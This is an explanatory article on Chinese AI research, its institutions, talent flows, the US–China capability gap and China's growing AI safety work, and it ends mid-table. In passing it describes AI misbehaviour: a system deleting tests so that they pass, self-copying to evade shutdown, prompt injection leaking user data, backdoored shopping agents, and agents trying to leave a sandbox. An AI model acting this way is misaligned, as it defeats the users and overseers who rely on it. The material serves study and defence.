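# Chinese AI research and cross-cultural expertise in AI safety outreach

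## What are AI safety outreach and cross-cultural expertise, and who takes part on the Chinese side?

AI safety outreach is the effort to inform researchers, companies and officials about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and involve them in reducing those risks. Much of it takes place between China and English-speaking countries, because American and Chinese developers build most of the most capable AI systems and a dangerous model released in one country can do damage in the other. Cross-cultural expertise here means a command of Chinese and English and a working knowledge of both sides' research, institutions and customs.

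### Basic terms

AI safety means work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, accidents or loss of control. It includes checking, before a chatbot is released, whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, distinguishes safety from security. It uses "security" to mean resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of a model's source code. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security.

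Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 was frontier AI then but no longer is. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a programmer asks a system to make some software pass its tests and the system deletes the tests, that is a small failure of alignment, because the system followed the literal instruction without producing anything useful to the programmer.

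Loss of control occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer can't reach and keep running after the developer orders a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues add that there must be no clear path to regaining control, so a runaway program that engineers switch off within an hour would not count.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes models this way. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so people outside China have a direct interest in how Chinese companies test a model before they publish it.

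### Three forms of outreach

Mass persuasion addresses the general public through books, articles and social media. A typical example is the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Native Mandarin speakers advised on the translation, according to *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Many Western AI safety groups have their roots in effective altruism, a movement for evidence-based charity. 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)* recommends a lot of caution in writing about the movement for Chinese readers, because such writing can easily backfire.

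Expert-to-expert contact is narrower. Researchers visit each other's conferences, compare test methods and sometimes write papers together. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) has given AI safety its own forum at its yearly conference, with Russell among the foreign speakers. Such contact may involve little persuasion. If a scientist shows colleagues a better way to test a model for deception, they can use it whether or not they share her worries about the future.

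Another form of outreach is advising governments, through draft laws, technical standards and briefings for officials. In China, two groups of legal scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one at the China University of Political Science and Law, have written proposals for a general AI law. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reported in its English-language newsletter, AI Safety in China, that by spring 2026 both groups were calling for rules on extreme risks, including loss of control. It is uncertain whether China will pass such a law. Western governments also receive advice of this kind. For example, think-tank analysts who follow Chinese AI testify before a US commission on relations with China. Nationality matters more in advising governments than in the other forms of outreach. 80,000 Hours judges that Chinese citizenship counts most in jobs close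 to the Chinese government, and that a mix of nationalities is often an advantage in work on coordination between China and the West.

### Why speaking Chinese is not enough

Cross-cultural expertise consists of language, technical knowledge, knowledge of institutions, and personal trust. Language alone takes years to learn. The Foreign Service Institute, which trains US diplomats, estimates that an English speaker needs about 2,200 class hours to reach professional proficiency in Mandarin, compared with 600 or fewer for French or Spanish. 80,000 Hours, which quotes these figures, suggests that fluency should mean being able to write a newspaper article about biotechnology in the language.

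Even a reader at that level could have misunderstood a guide that China's Ministry of State Security published in March 2026, titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" in *AI Safety in China*'s translation. The lobster was OpenClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) that had spread rapidly among Chinese users, and the ministry was warning that it could become a channel for misinformation. A week earlier, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, had warned of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page that cause an agent reading it to leak its user's data. An interpreter has to understand that attack to explain it in either language, however good her Chinese is.

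Knowledge of institutions means knowing who issued a document and what force it has. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng of Concordia AI describes Chinese AI policy as a set of layers that run from binding regulation to voluntary standards. A reader who doesn't know which layer a document belongs to can badly misjudge it. For example, IAPS describes a technical standard for testing the output of generative AI. An early draft mentioned "long-term risks", including deception by AI systems and help with biological weapons. When the drafters began to turn the standard into a more authoritative national one, their first version left those risks out. Someone who translated only the early draft, however accurately, would have given a Western audience the impression that Chinese standard-setters were further along in addressing these risks than they were.

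Personal trust is the hardest part to define. An engineer may tell a former classmate which tests her company skipped, but not a stranger who has read all the right documents. 80,000 Hours therefore asks for strong networks, good judgement and the ability to empathise across cultures, and notes that empathy is hard to maintain among colleagues who don't empathise with the other country. These lists are based on experience, not measurement. The nonprofit calls its guide a "shallow investigation" and says it knows only a few people who have really tried to acquire the skill.

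### A short guide to the Chinese institutions

The main companies that train and sell the models include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Tencent, Huawei, Baidu and Z.ai, a startup that came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. 80,000 Hours judges that most Chinese companies of this rank have done at least some work relevant to safety. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents.

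Laboratories with university or state backing also take part alongside the companies. Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support Chinese industry and produce technical breakthroughs, but its researchers also built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. BAAI develops advanced AI in Beijing but is better known abroad for bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together. The Alignment and Interaction Research Lab at Peking University publishes research on alignment.

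The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and its main regulator of generative AI. Rules in force since 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the CAC had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. The CAC shares AI governance with other agencies. During the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, it issued an initiative on trustworthy AI agents, while the industry ministry and the state planning commission each issued an action plan, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

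TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the detailed documents on what companies should test and how. It also issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary guide to AI risks first published in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that CNCERT, guided by the CAC, organised research institutes and companies to draft the second version, which was released about a year later. A third version followed in September 2026. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group solely for AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and his four deputies come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security. A foreigner who knows the laboratory's director therefore also knows the person who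 leads the drafting of the standards, a connection that translated organisation charts tend not to show.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry, and it also tests AI models. It has a leading role in China's AI industry alliance, which IAPS thinks probably gives it considerable influence over companies. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the scholar Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, reports that companies could register for the year's first round of tests. CAICT had just extended its safety benchmark to deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks. It has usually published results without company names, so outsiders learn more about the industry than about any one developer.

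Some scholars advise the state directly. The dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance chairs an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up. The institute's honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Zeng Yi, who leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on another such committee. Several organizations in this guide also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes CnAISDA as effectively a consortium, with no clear sign that it is a government office.

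80,000 Hours counts Chinese participants' ties to the state as an advantage, because a think tank attached to a ministry has a shorter route to policy than most think tanks in Britain or America. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues instead that the Communist Party's political goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. Both can be true of the same person, since a professor who sits on a ministry's committee may take an idea to the minister and, for the same reason, may decline to criticise the minister's policy in front of foreigners.

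### Official and unofficial dialogue

Official dialogue, or Track 1, means talks between governments. Delegates speak for their states and can make commitments on their behalf, so they seldom stray from their instructions. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that China and the United States had launched a dialogue on AI.

Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scientists, scholars and former officials who do not speak for their governments. They cannot make commitments for their governments, but they can try out a proposal, admit a doubt or describe a technical problem without creating a national position, and afterwards brief officials at home. Examples include the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists, and a workshop on AI crises held alongside the Munich Security Conference in early 2026 by Concordia AI, two Tsinghua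 institutes, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two Oxford groups.

The two tracks are less distinct on the Chinese side, where many universities and think tanks answer to the state. When Fu Ying attends a meeting as a Tsinghua scholar, her foreign counterparts can reasonably assume that what they tell her may reach the foreign ministry. Some would share less with her for that reason, while others would invite her because of it.

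### What each side needs to know

Suppose a Chinese and an American company each train a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The American company and its government would want to know whether the Chinese developer tests for that ability, whether it plans to publish the weights, and which office in Beijing could delay the release. The Chinese developer would have the same questions about the American company and the agencies in its country. If something went wrong, each would need to know whom to call and whether to believe the answer. Who can tell each side what it needs to know about the other?

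Such knowledge is scarce in the West. Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, the opening notice of an American nonprofit's newsletter, explains why. The sources are in Chinese, several agencies share responsibility for regulation, and there is more material than any single group can follow. As a result, the nonprofit says, people often discuss international coordination with an incomplete or outdated picture of what their Chinese counterparts do. The nonprofit has an interest in saying so, since its newsletter is meant to fill this gap, but others make similar observations. Ding has pointed out that Chinese translators quickly pick up Western coverage of AI, while little Chinese coverage reaches the West. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast host's account of a visit, gives a more recent example of this pattern, though only an anecdotal one. One large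 Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American discussion of AI safety every day and files a report, whereas, by the host's account, no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university.

80,000 Hours guessed that as of 2021 only around 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance. The field has grown since then, and in spring 2026 Concordia AI alone was about to hire seven more people.

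## How did AI research in China grow, and how close is it to the frontier?

China was training AI researchers in large numbers well before it could offer them work at the frontier. Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that studied the Chinese economy, counted how many researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest and most selective AI conferences, had taken their first degree in China. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reports that she found around 100 in 2009, or 14% of all authors, and nearly 1,000 in 2018, or about a quarter. MacroPolo (2019) published her estimate that about three-quarters of the 2,800 China-educated authors of that decade worked outside China, and that 85% of those who had left had gone to the United States.

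### The 2017 plan and the new laboratories

The Chinese government singled out AI for special attention as early as 2012. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to the plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

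It is hard to say how much the plan achieved. The biggest yearly rise in Ma's count came between 2017 and 2018, just after the plan's publication, and MIT Technology Review credits the government's push. A plan can quickly bring money and status to a field, but training a researcher takes longer than a year, and almost everyone who published at NeurIPS in 2018 must have finished a first degree before the plan existed. The number of China-educated authors had also already been growing for years.

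The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 and Shanghai AI Lab in 2020. Some researchers returned from abroad to start companies. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) give the example of Yang Zhilin. He completed his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua in 2015, then went to the United States for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he wrote widely cited papers with some of the field's most influential researchers. He returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023.

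DeepSeek also dates from 2023. According to an unnamed source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, the company was looking in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, for something that would have an impact, and its ideas included nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. The source thought that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. A guest in *DeepSeek*, an interview from ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, said that the company had run its own data centre since about 2019 and was under no pressure to make money from its models, which left its staff free to experiment.

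### DeepSeek-R1 and the open-weight models of 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built to reason through difficult problems, and published its weights. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the shock came from the reported training cost of $6 million. That figure was for V3, the model R1 was built on, and by DeepSeek's own account it covered only the final training run. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites expert estimates that the full computing cost was closer to $500 million.

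Other Chinese companies also moved towards open weights. Baidu had kept its models closed but began to release the weights of some flagship models, according to a brief from Stanford University's AI research institute, Stanford HAI. Egypt Independent reported that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama, the model family of the American company Meta, in September 2025 as the most-downloaded open model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. It also reported that two startups listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, with Z.ai raising $560 million and MiniMax $620 million.

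Chinese companies released models in quick succession in 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January and Kimi K2.6 in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.1 in April. Kimi K3 followed in July, days before China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke about AI at the Shanghai conference. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether Beijing had any way to catch a really dangerous model before its developer published the weights.

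Good test scores don't show whether a model is useful in practice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement about it. This is surely an exaggeration. They judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, by contrast, can do many of the programming and agent tasks from which Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, made its money. This change matters for safety because a model that can do paid programming work is also more useful to someone who wants to write code for a cyberattack.

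### How the counting rule changes the result

China leads the world in AI research on some measures and is well behind the United States on others. Much of the disagreement comes from choosing what to count, as with the 2019 NeurIPS authors. The Paulson Institute, MacroPolo's parent organisation, sampled 675 of them for its Global AI Talent Tracker, and Sheehan and Zhuang reuse the data.

Of the 675 researchers, 29% (about 196) earned their first degree in China and 20% (about 135) in the United States. The country of a first degree is a rough indicator of where someone grew up. In 2019, 11% of the same group (about 74) worked in China and 59% (about 398) in the United States. China's total is therefore almost one and a half times the American total when researchers are counted by first degree, but less than a fifth of it when they are counted by where they worked.

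Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts citations, which the talent tracker doesn't, and assigns papers to countries by where their authors work. It shows that China's lead over the United States shrinks as the measure gives more weight to influence, and disappears among the 100 most-cited papers. In 2024 China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers and the United States 7.3%, a ratio of about 2.4. China's share of all citations was 20.6% and the American share 12.6%, a ratio of about 1.6. Of the year's 100 most-cited papers, 41 had an author at a Chinese institution and 46 had one at an American institution.

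| What is counted | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 authors, by first degree | 29% | 20% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| The same authors, by workplace | 11% | 59% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| AI papers in 2024, by workplace | 17.8% | 7.3% | Stanford HAI |
| AI citations in 2024, by workplace | 20.6% | 12.6% | Stanford HAI |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 41 | 46 | Stanford HAI |

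The top 100 has also moved in China's favour. In 2021 the United States had 64 of these papers and China 33. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. The list can still change because recent papers are still being cited.

The Stanford figures have a larger weakness: the database could not identify a country for 39% of the 2024 papers. Excluding those papers raises China's share to about 29% and the American share to 12%. The ratio between the two stays the same, but this assumes that the missing papers are distributed like the rest, which nobody has shown. The count also covers only English-language publications, so it misses work that Chinese researchers publish only in Chinese.

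Patents show the same split between volume and influence. China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12%, but American patents receive more than half of all citations from later patents. The United States leads in the number of notable models. Stanford HAI counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025, from a list that the research institute Epoch AI compiles by hand. Stanford HAI gives 59 and 35 in the web edition of the same chapter, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the ratio is almost the same.

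Counting researchers by where they work is useful for predicting what Chinese laboratories will build, because regulators in Beijing have authority over people who work in China. To find people who can explain one research community to the other, it is better to start with where researchers earned their first degree, because someone who studied in Nanjing and works in California probably knows both.

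### Who stayed abroad, who returned and who never left

In the 2019 sample, 100 people had a first degree from China and a post at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang found that in 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries. This is close to the long-run pattern, in which about 90% of Chinese students who earn a doctorate in the United States stay long term. The result surprised them because studies across many disciplines had found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese scientists going home.

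The ten who went back have had a large influence for such a small group. Yang and one other founded startups, two took senior posts at Chinese technology giants, and five became professors at leading universities. Yang's startup, Moonshot, has since raised more than a billion dollars, so a simple headcount understates the effect of his return.

The 87 are also weak evidence about younger researchers, since all of them had reached the United States by 2019. When the Paulson Institute repeated its study with researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2022, people with a Chinese first degree made up nearly half of the sample. Chinese institutions employed 28% of all authors, up from 11% three years earlier, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the United States has kept the Chinese researchers it already had but may be attracting fewer new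 ones. The reasons they give include visa trouble and better jobs in China. Their conclusion is consistent with Stanford HAI's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers of all nationalities moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

DeepSeek built its models with a team made up mostly of people who stayed in China. Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people named on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had belonged to an American one, most of them for a single year. In an update published by the Hoover Institution in June 2026, they extended the study to seven papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. This larger group had 356 people, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers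 in China.

These percentages are approximate, partly because DeepSeek's author lists include data annotators and business and compliance staff as well as researchers. The career histories may also contain errors. The 2025 study lists a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company among the current American employers of DeepSeek's authors. It seems more likely that the catalogue merged two people with the same name than that a DeepSeek author works at a children's hospital. This happens easily when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Such errors would mostly add false foreign affiliations, so the true share of authors who never left China could well be higher than 53.5%.

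Johnston and Zegart also report that 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China, and they take this as a sign that America trains researchers who then leave. The data are too limited to support that conclusion, because everyone in the sample contributed to a Chinese company's papers. A Chinese graduate who took a doctorate at Stanford and stayed on at Google could not appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample has the opposite restriction, because everyone in it was already working in America. The two results are compatible. Most of the Chinese researchers who had established themselves in the United States by 2019 stayed, while China trained enough people at home to build a leading laboratory without them.

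### How many months behind?

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. A Chinese model's lag is how long before its release an American model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind.

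Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. A later Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026.

These two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the gap has shrunk from seven months to four. The seven-month figure is an average over about three years for all Chinese models. The four-month figure covers only the first part of 2026 and applies to open-weight models from any country, although the strongest in Epoch's data were Chinese. It should be compared with Epoch AI's earlier result for open-weight models, which was a lag of three months and about seven points. By that comparison, the gap had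 widened a little, as Epoch AI pointed out in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These figures don't include Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which appeared later.

On the index, Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight months apart, so the estimated lag of any single model is imprecise. Developers can also prepare for well-known public tests on purpose, or train on the questions by accident. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, the index understates the gap.

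Stanford HAI reached a very different conclusion in the technical performance chapter of its 2026 index, which describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. Business Today (2026) quotes the index as finding that models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, that R1 had briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7%.

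Part of this disagreement is about units. Epoch found a gap of eight points between open and closed models, which is only about 5% of the 158 points that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored in April 2026 but corresponds to four months of progress. Another part is a real conflict, because Chinese models can't have taken the lead several times if every frontier model since 2023 was American. Epoch's index is probably the better guide to general ability, because it combines many tests, so one good result is less likely to put a model on top. On a single test, or in the judgment of ordinary users, the best Chinese and American models may well be nearly level.

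More recent estimates stay close to Epoch's average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from almost two years after R1, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American companies. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. They can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy similar training data at lower prices, and train on the output of American models (distillation). The estimate of 13 to 14 months is a guess about a hypothetical situation, so it is much less certain than the measured lag.

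### Zilan Qian's case against "catching up"

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that American companies could slow their work on AI only by as much as their lead over China allowed. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, responded in ChinaTalk that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large the lead would have to be. She thinks the fear of China comes less from measured capabilities than from six beliefs about Chinese strengths. Three are that talent, electricity and data drive China's progress. The other three are that commercial success, the popularity of its open-weight models and the spread of AI through its economy make up for weaker models. In her view most of the six have little bearing on the frontier, and the claims behind them are often misleading because people mistake ambitions for achievements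 and resources for capabilities, and treat single examples as typical.

Qian argues that a few famous returnees such as Yang don't amount to a brain drain, citing the finding that 87 of 100 stayed. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. They also lack chips, so their researchers can try fewer ideas. Qian adds that even if people did start to leave America, they would leave too slowly to affect the frontier during a slowdown.

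China lacks advanced chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian says that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that China has less per person. More importantly, AI developers can't use that electricity without chips.

The belief that China has a data advantage rests on its size and its surveillance system. But models first learn from huge amounts of ordinary text, and Qian explains that both countries use much the same material for this. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their content to themselves. Much recent progress comes from a later stage, post-training, in which developers improve a model with specialised tasks and examples. SemiAnalysis estimated that post-training took about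 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024, and projected 55% for late 2026. Surveillance footage doesn't help much with post-training, and China's industry for producing specialised training data is still young.

Qian's argument is convincing on electricity and data, where she shows how a resource fails to turn into a better model, but weaker on talent. She writes that the evidence still shows a one-way flow of AI talent from China to the United States, but ten people in the Carnegie sample went the other way, as did most of the DeepSeek authors with experience abroad. The larger change is that more Chinese researchers never leave, which wouldn't show up in a study of people who were already in America. Her point about timing still holds, because a slowdown of a year or two would be over before a new generation of students made much difference.

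China's commercial success and the popularity of its open-weight models are supposed to compensate for its weaker models. On commercial success, the figures support Qian. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast from Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, reports that roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (those adapted from an existing model) now build on Chinese ones. This popularity doesn't bring China closer to the frontier, so Qian can fairly call it irrelevant to how much America can slow down. But it is very relevant to safety, because any flaw that a Chinese developer leaves in a model can pass into thousands of adapted copies around the world.

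Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, doubts that one number can describe a lead. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* he proposes asking which tasks a skilled user can do with one country's products but not with the other's. American models can do some things that no Chinese model can, but someone who needs to run a strong model on her own computers without the developer's permission may have only Chinese models to choose from. By this definition, both countries have a lead, and its size depends on the user.

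The best evidence for a narrowing gap is the Chinese models of summer 2026. Webster told the *New York Times* that these models are excellent partly because of real innovation, not only because of distillation. *The Imitation Trap* says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on making models more efficient, but that Chinese equivalents of new American products still tend to arrive four to six months later. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation.

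A lag of four to seven months is short, and Chinese developers have had to improve about as fast as American ones, with far fewer chips, to hold it steady. Qian therefore goes too far when she writes that Epoch's index shows China "nowhere close to catching up". The claim that the gap has closed doesn't fit Epoch's figures either. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Qian, ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours all want to show that the United States could slow down safely. Transformer documents that American companies that warn of a Chinese lead often want lighter regulation or government contracts.

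The length of the lag matters to people who work on AI safety, whether it is growing or shrinking. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, released in 2026, as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects China to have an equally capable model within months. If the Chinese developer releases its model openly, as is usual in China, anyone will be able to download it. About half a year would then pass between the first American warning about a dangerous ability and its appearance in an open Chinese model. Any exchange between the two sides about how to test for that ability would have to happen in that time.

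## How much AI safety work is done in China, and who pays for it?

Testing a model for a dangerous ability within six months requires people who already know how to run the test. China has a growing number of them, mostly at universities and state-backed laboratories. Concordia AI has counted their papers since 2023.

### Papers and research groups

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 safety papers a month in the six months to spring 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. A paper or preprint counts if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it studies a frontier model, meaning either a large general-purpose model or one built for scientific research. This rule excludes a lot of relevant work, such as a new method for explaining what happens inside a small language model, even if the method would later work on a large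 one. It also excludes research on protecting a model's weights from theft, which Concordia AI treats as security rather than safety.

In its next report, covering May 2024 to June 2025, Concordia AI counted 26 papers a month, up from 11 a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025). The 11 is lower than the earlier figure of nearly 15, probably because Concordia AI used a full year as its baseline. The average over all 13 months of the 2024 count is about ten. The 2026 report found that monthly output grew by roughly another 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, as the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. Starting from 26, that would mean about 42 papers a month. This estimate is rough because 26 was the average for a year in which output was rising, so the figure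 for June 2025 alone may have been higher.

Chinese AI safety research grew from six papers a month to around 40 in three years, which is fast, though from a small base. This doesn't mean safety is a larger share of Chinese AI research, since the rest of the field may have grown as fast.

In 2024 Concordia AI also listed 11 key research groups. To qualify, a group needed a member who had been among the last two or three authors, who usually guide the work, on at least three frontier safety papers. The previous list had 13 groups. The new one was shorter because Concordia AI used stricter criteria, although the number of groups with some interest in safety had grown. Most of the 11 were at universities in Beijing and Shanghai, but the list also included Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The ByteDance researchers who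 did the safety work lived in the United States, so it is unclear whether their work should count as Chinese. ZDNet Korea reports that the number of groups had tripled by 2025. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk.

Concordia AI also tried to judge quality. In eight of the 11 groups, a leading safety author had a best-paper award or nomination, or ranked among the top 2% of scientists in the field by citations. Such honours can be for earlier work on other subjects, so they are better evidence that respected scientists have moved into AI safety than that their safety papers are good.

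In 2024 alignment was the most common topic in Chinese AI safety research, and few papers were about how frontier models work internally. A year later, according to ZDNet Korea, Chinese researchers were actively working on that question, on detecting deception by AI systems, and on aligning systems more capable than people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports on further papers about safer protein models and measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves.

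### What the researchers do

Developers need more than a test score to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so Shanghai AI Lab has proposed thresholds. In summer 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, it published a risk framework written with Concordia AI, along with the results of its own tests. For each risk, the lab sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line at the level it considers intolerable. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use while its developer keeps monitoring it. If a model falls between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or release.

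The researchers applied this scheme to seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research and development outside human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. None of the recent frontier models they tested crossed a red line, but some crossed yellow ones. These results depend on where the laboratory drew the lines, and it has a stake in the outcome because it trains its own models. Still, it decided in advance which results should stop a release, which is harder to do honestly once a model is ready.

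People can't reliably check the work of an AI system that is better at a task than they are. Yang Yaodong's alignment group at Peking University works on this problem. One method it has studied, weak-to-strong correction, gives part of the checking to a smaller model, which learns to revise a larger model's answers. The developer then has to train only the smaller model, but that model may miss errors that only a stronger system could recognise. In 2024 Concordia AI described Chinese work on this kind of supervision as preliminary.

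Other researchers at the university worked with Tencent's WeChat AI team on backdoors, which an attacker creates by training a model to behave normally until a certain cue appears. For example, a shopping agent might compare products honestly until a customer asks for running shoes, and then always pick the same brand. The researchers had substantial success attacking agents that shop online and agents that operate other software. Their finding is most relevant to developers who build on models trained by others, as thousands now do with Chinese open-weight models.

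A computer vision group at Peking University found that they could use a simple linear formula to work out how a language model represented beliefs from its internal activity. They took this as a sign that language models have some ability to track what others think. Such a method is useful to people trying to detect deception, because deceiving a person involves keeping track of what that person believes.

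Companies do some of this research too. In September 2026, Alibaba's AI group published a study of whether agents try to leave a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, to look for answers elsewhere. The study compared Alibaba's latest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Alex Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try, and that Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

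### What companies publish about their own models

Concordia AI's 2025 report covered 13 leading Chinese developers. Nine had published technical reports, but only three of these gave specific results from safety tests, and none gave results on chemical and biological weapons or on loss of control. In the 2026 report, five of ten leading developers had published safety results with at least one release over the past year. The share roughly doubled, but this reflects only two more companies, and the samples are small and differ in size.

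SemiAnalysis got a much lower figure by counting models instead of companies. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies and found safety results for 31 of them. Only nine of those 31 releases had results available by launch.

| What the researchers counted | Period | With published safety results | Reported by |
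|---|---|---|---|
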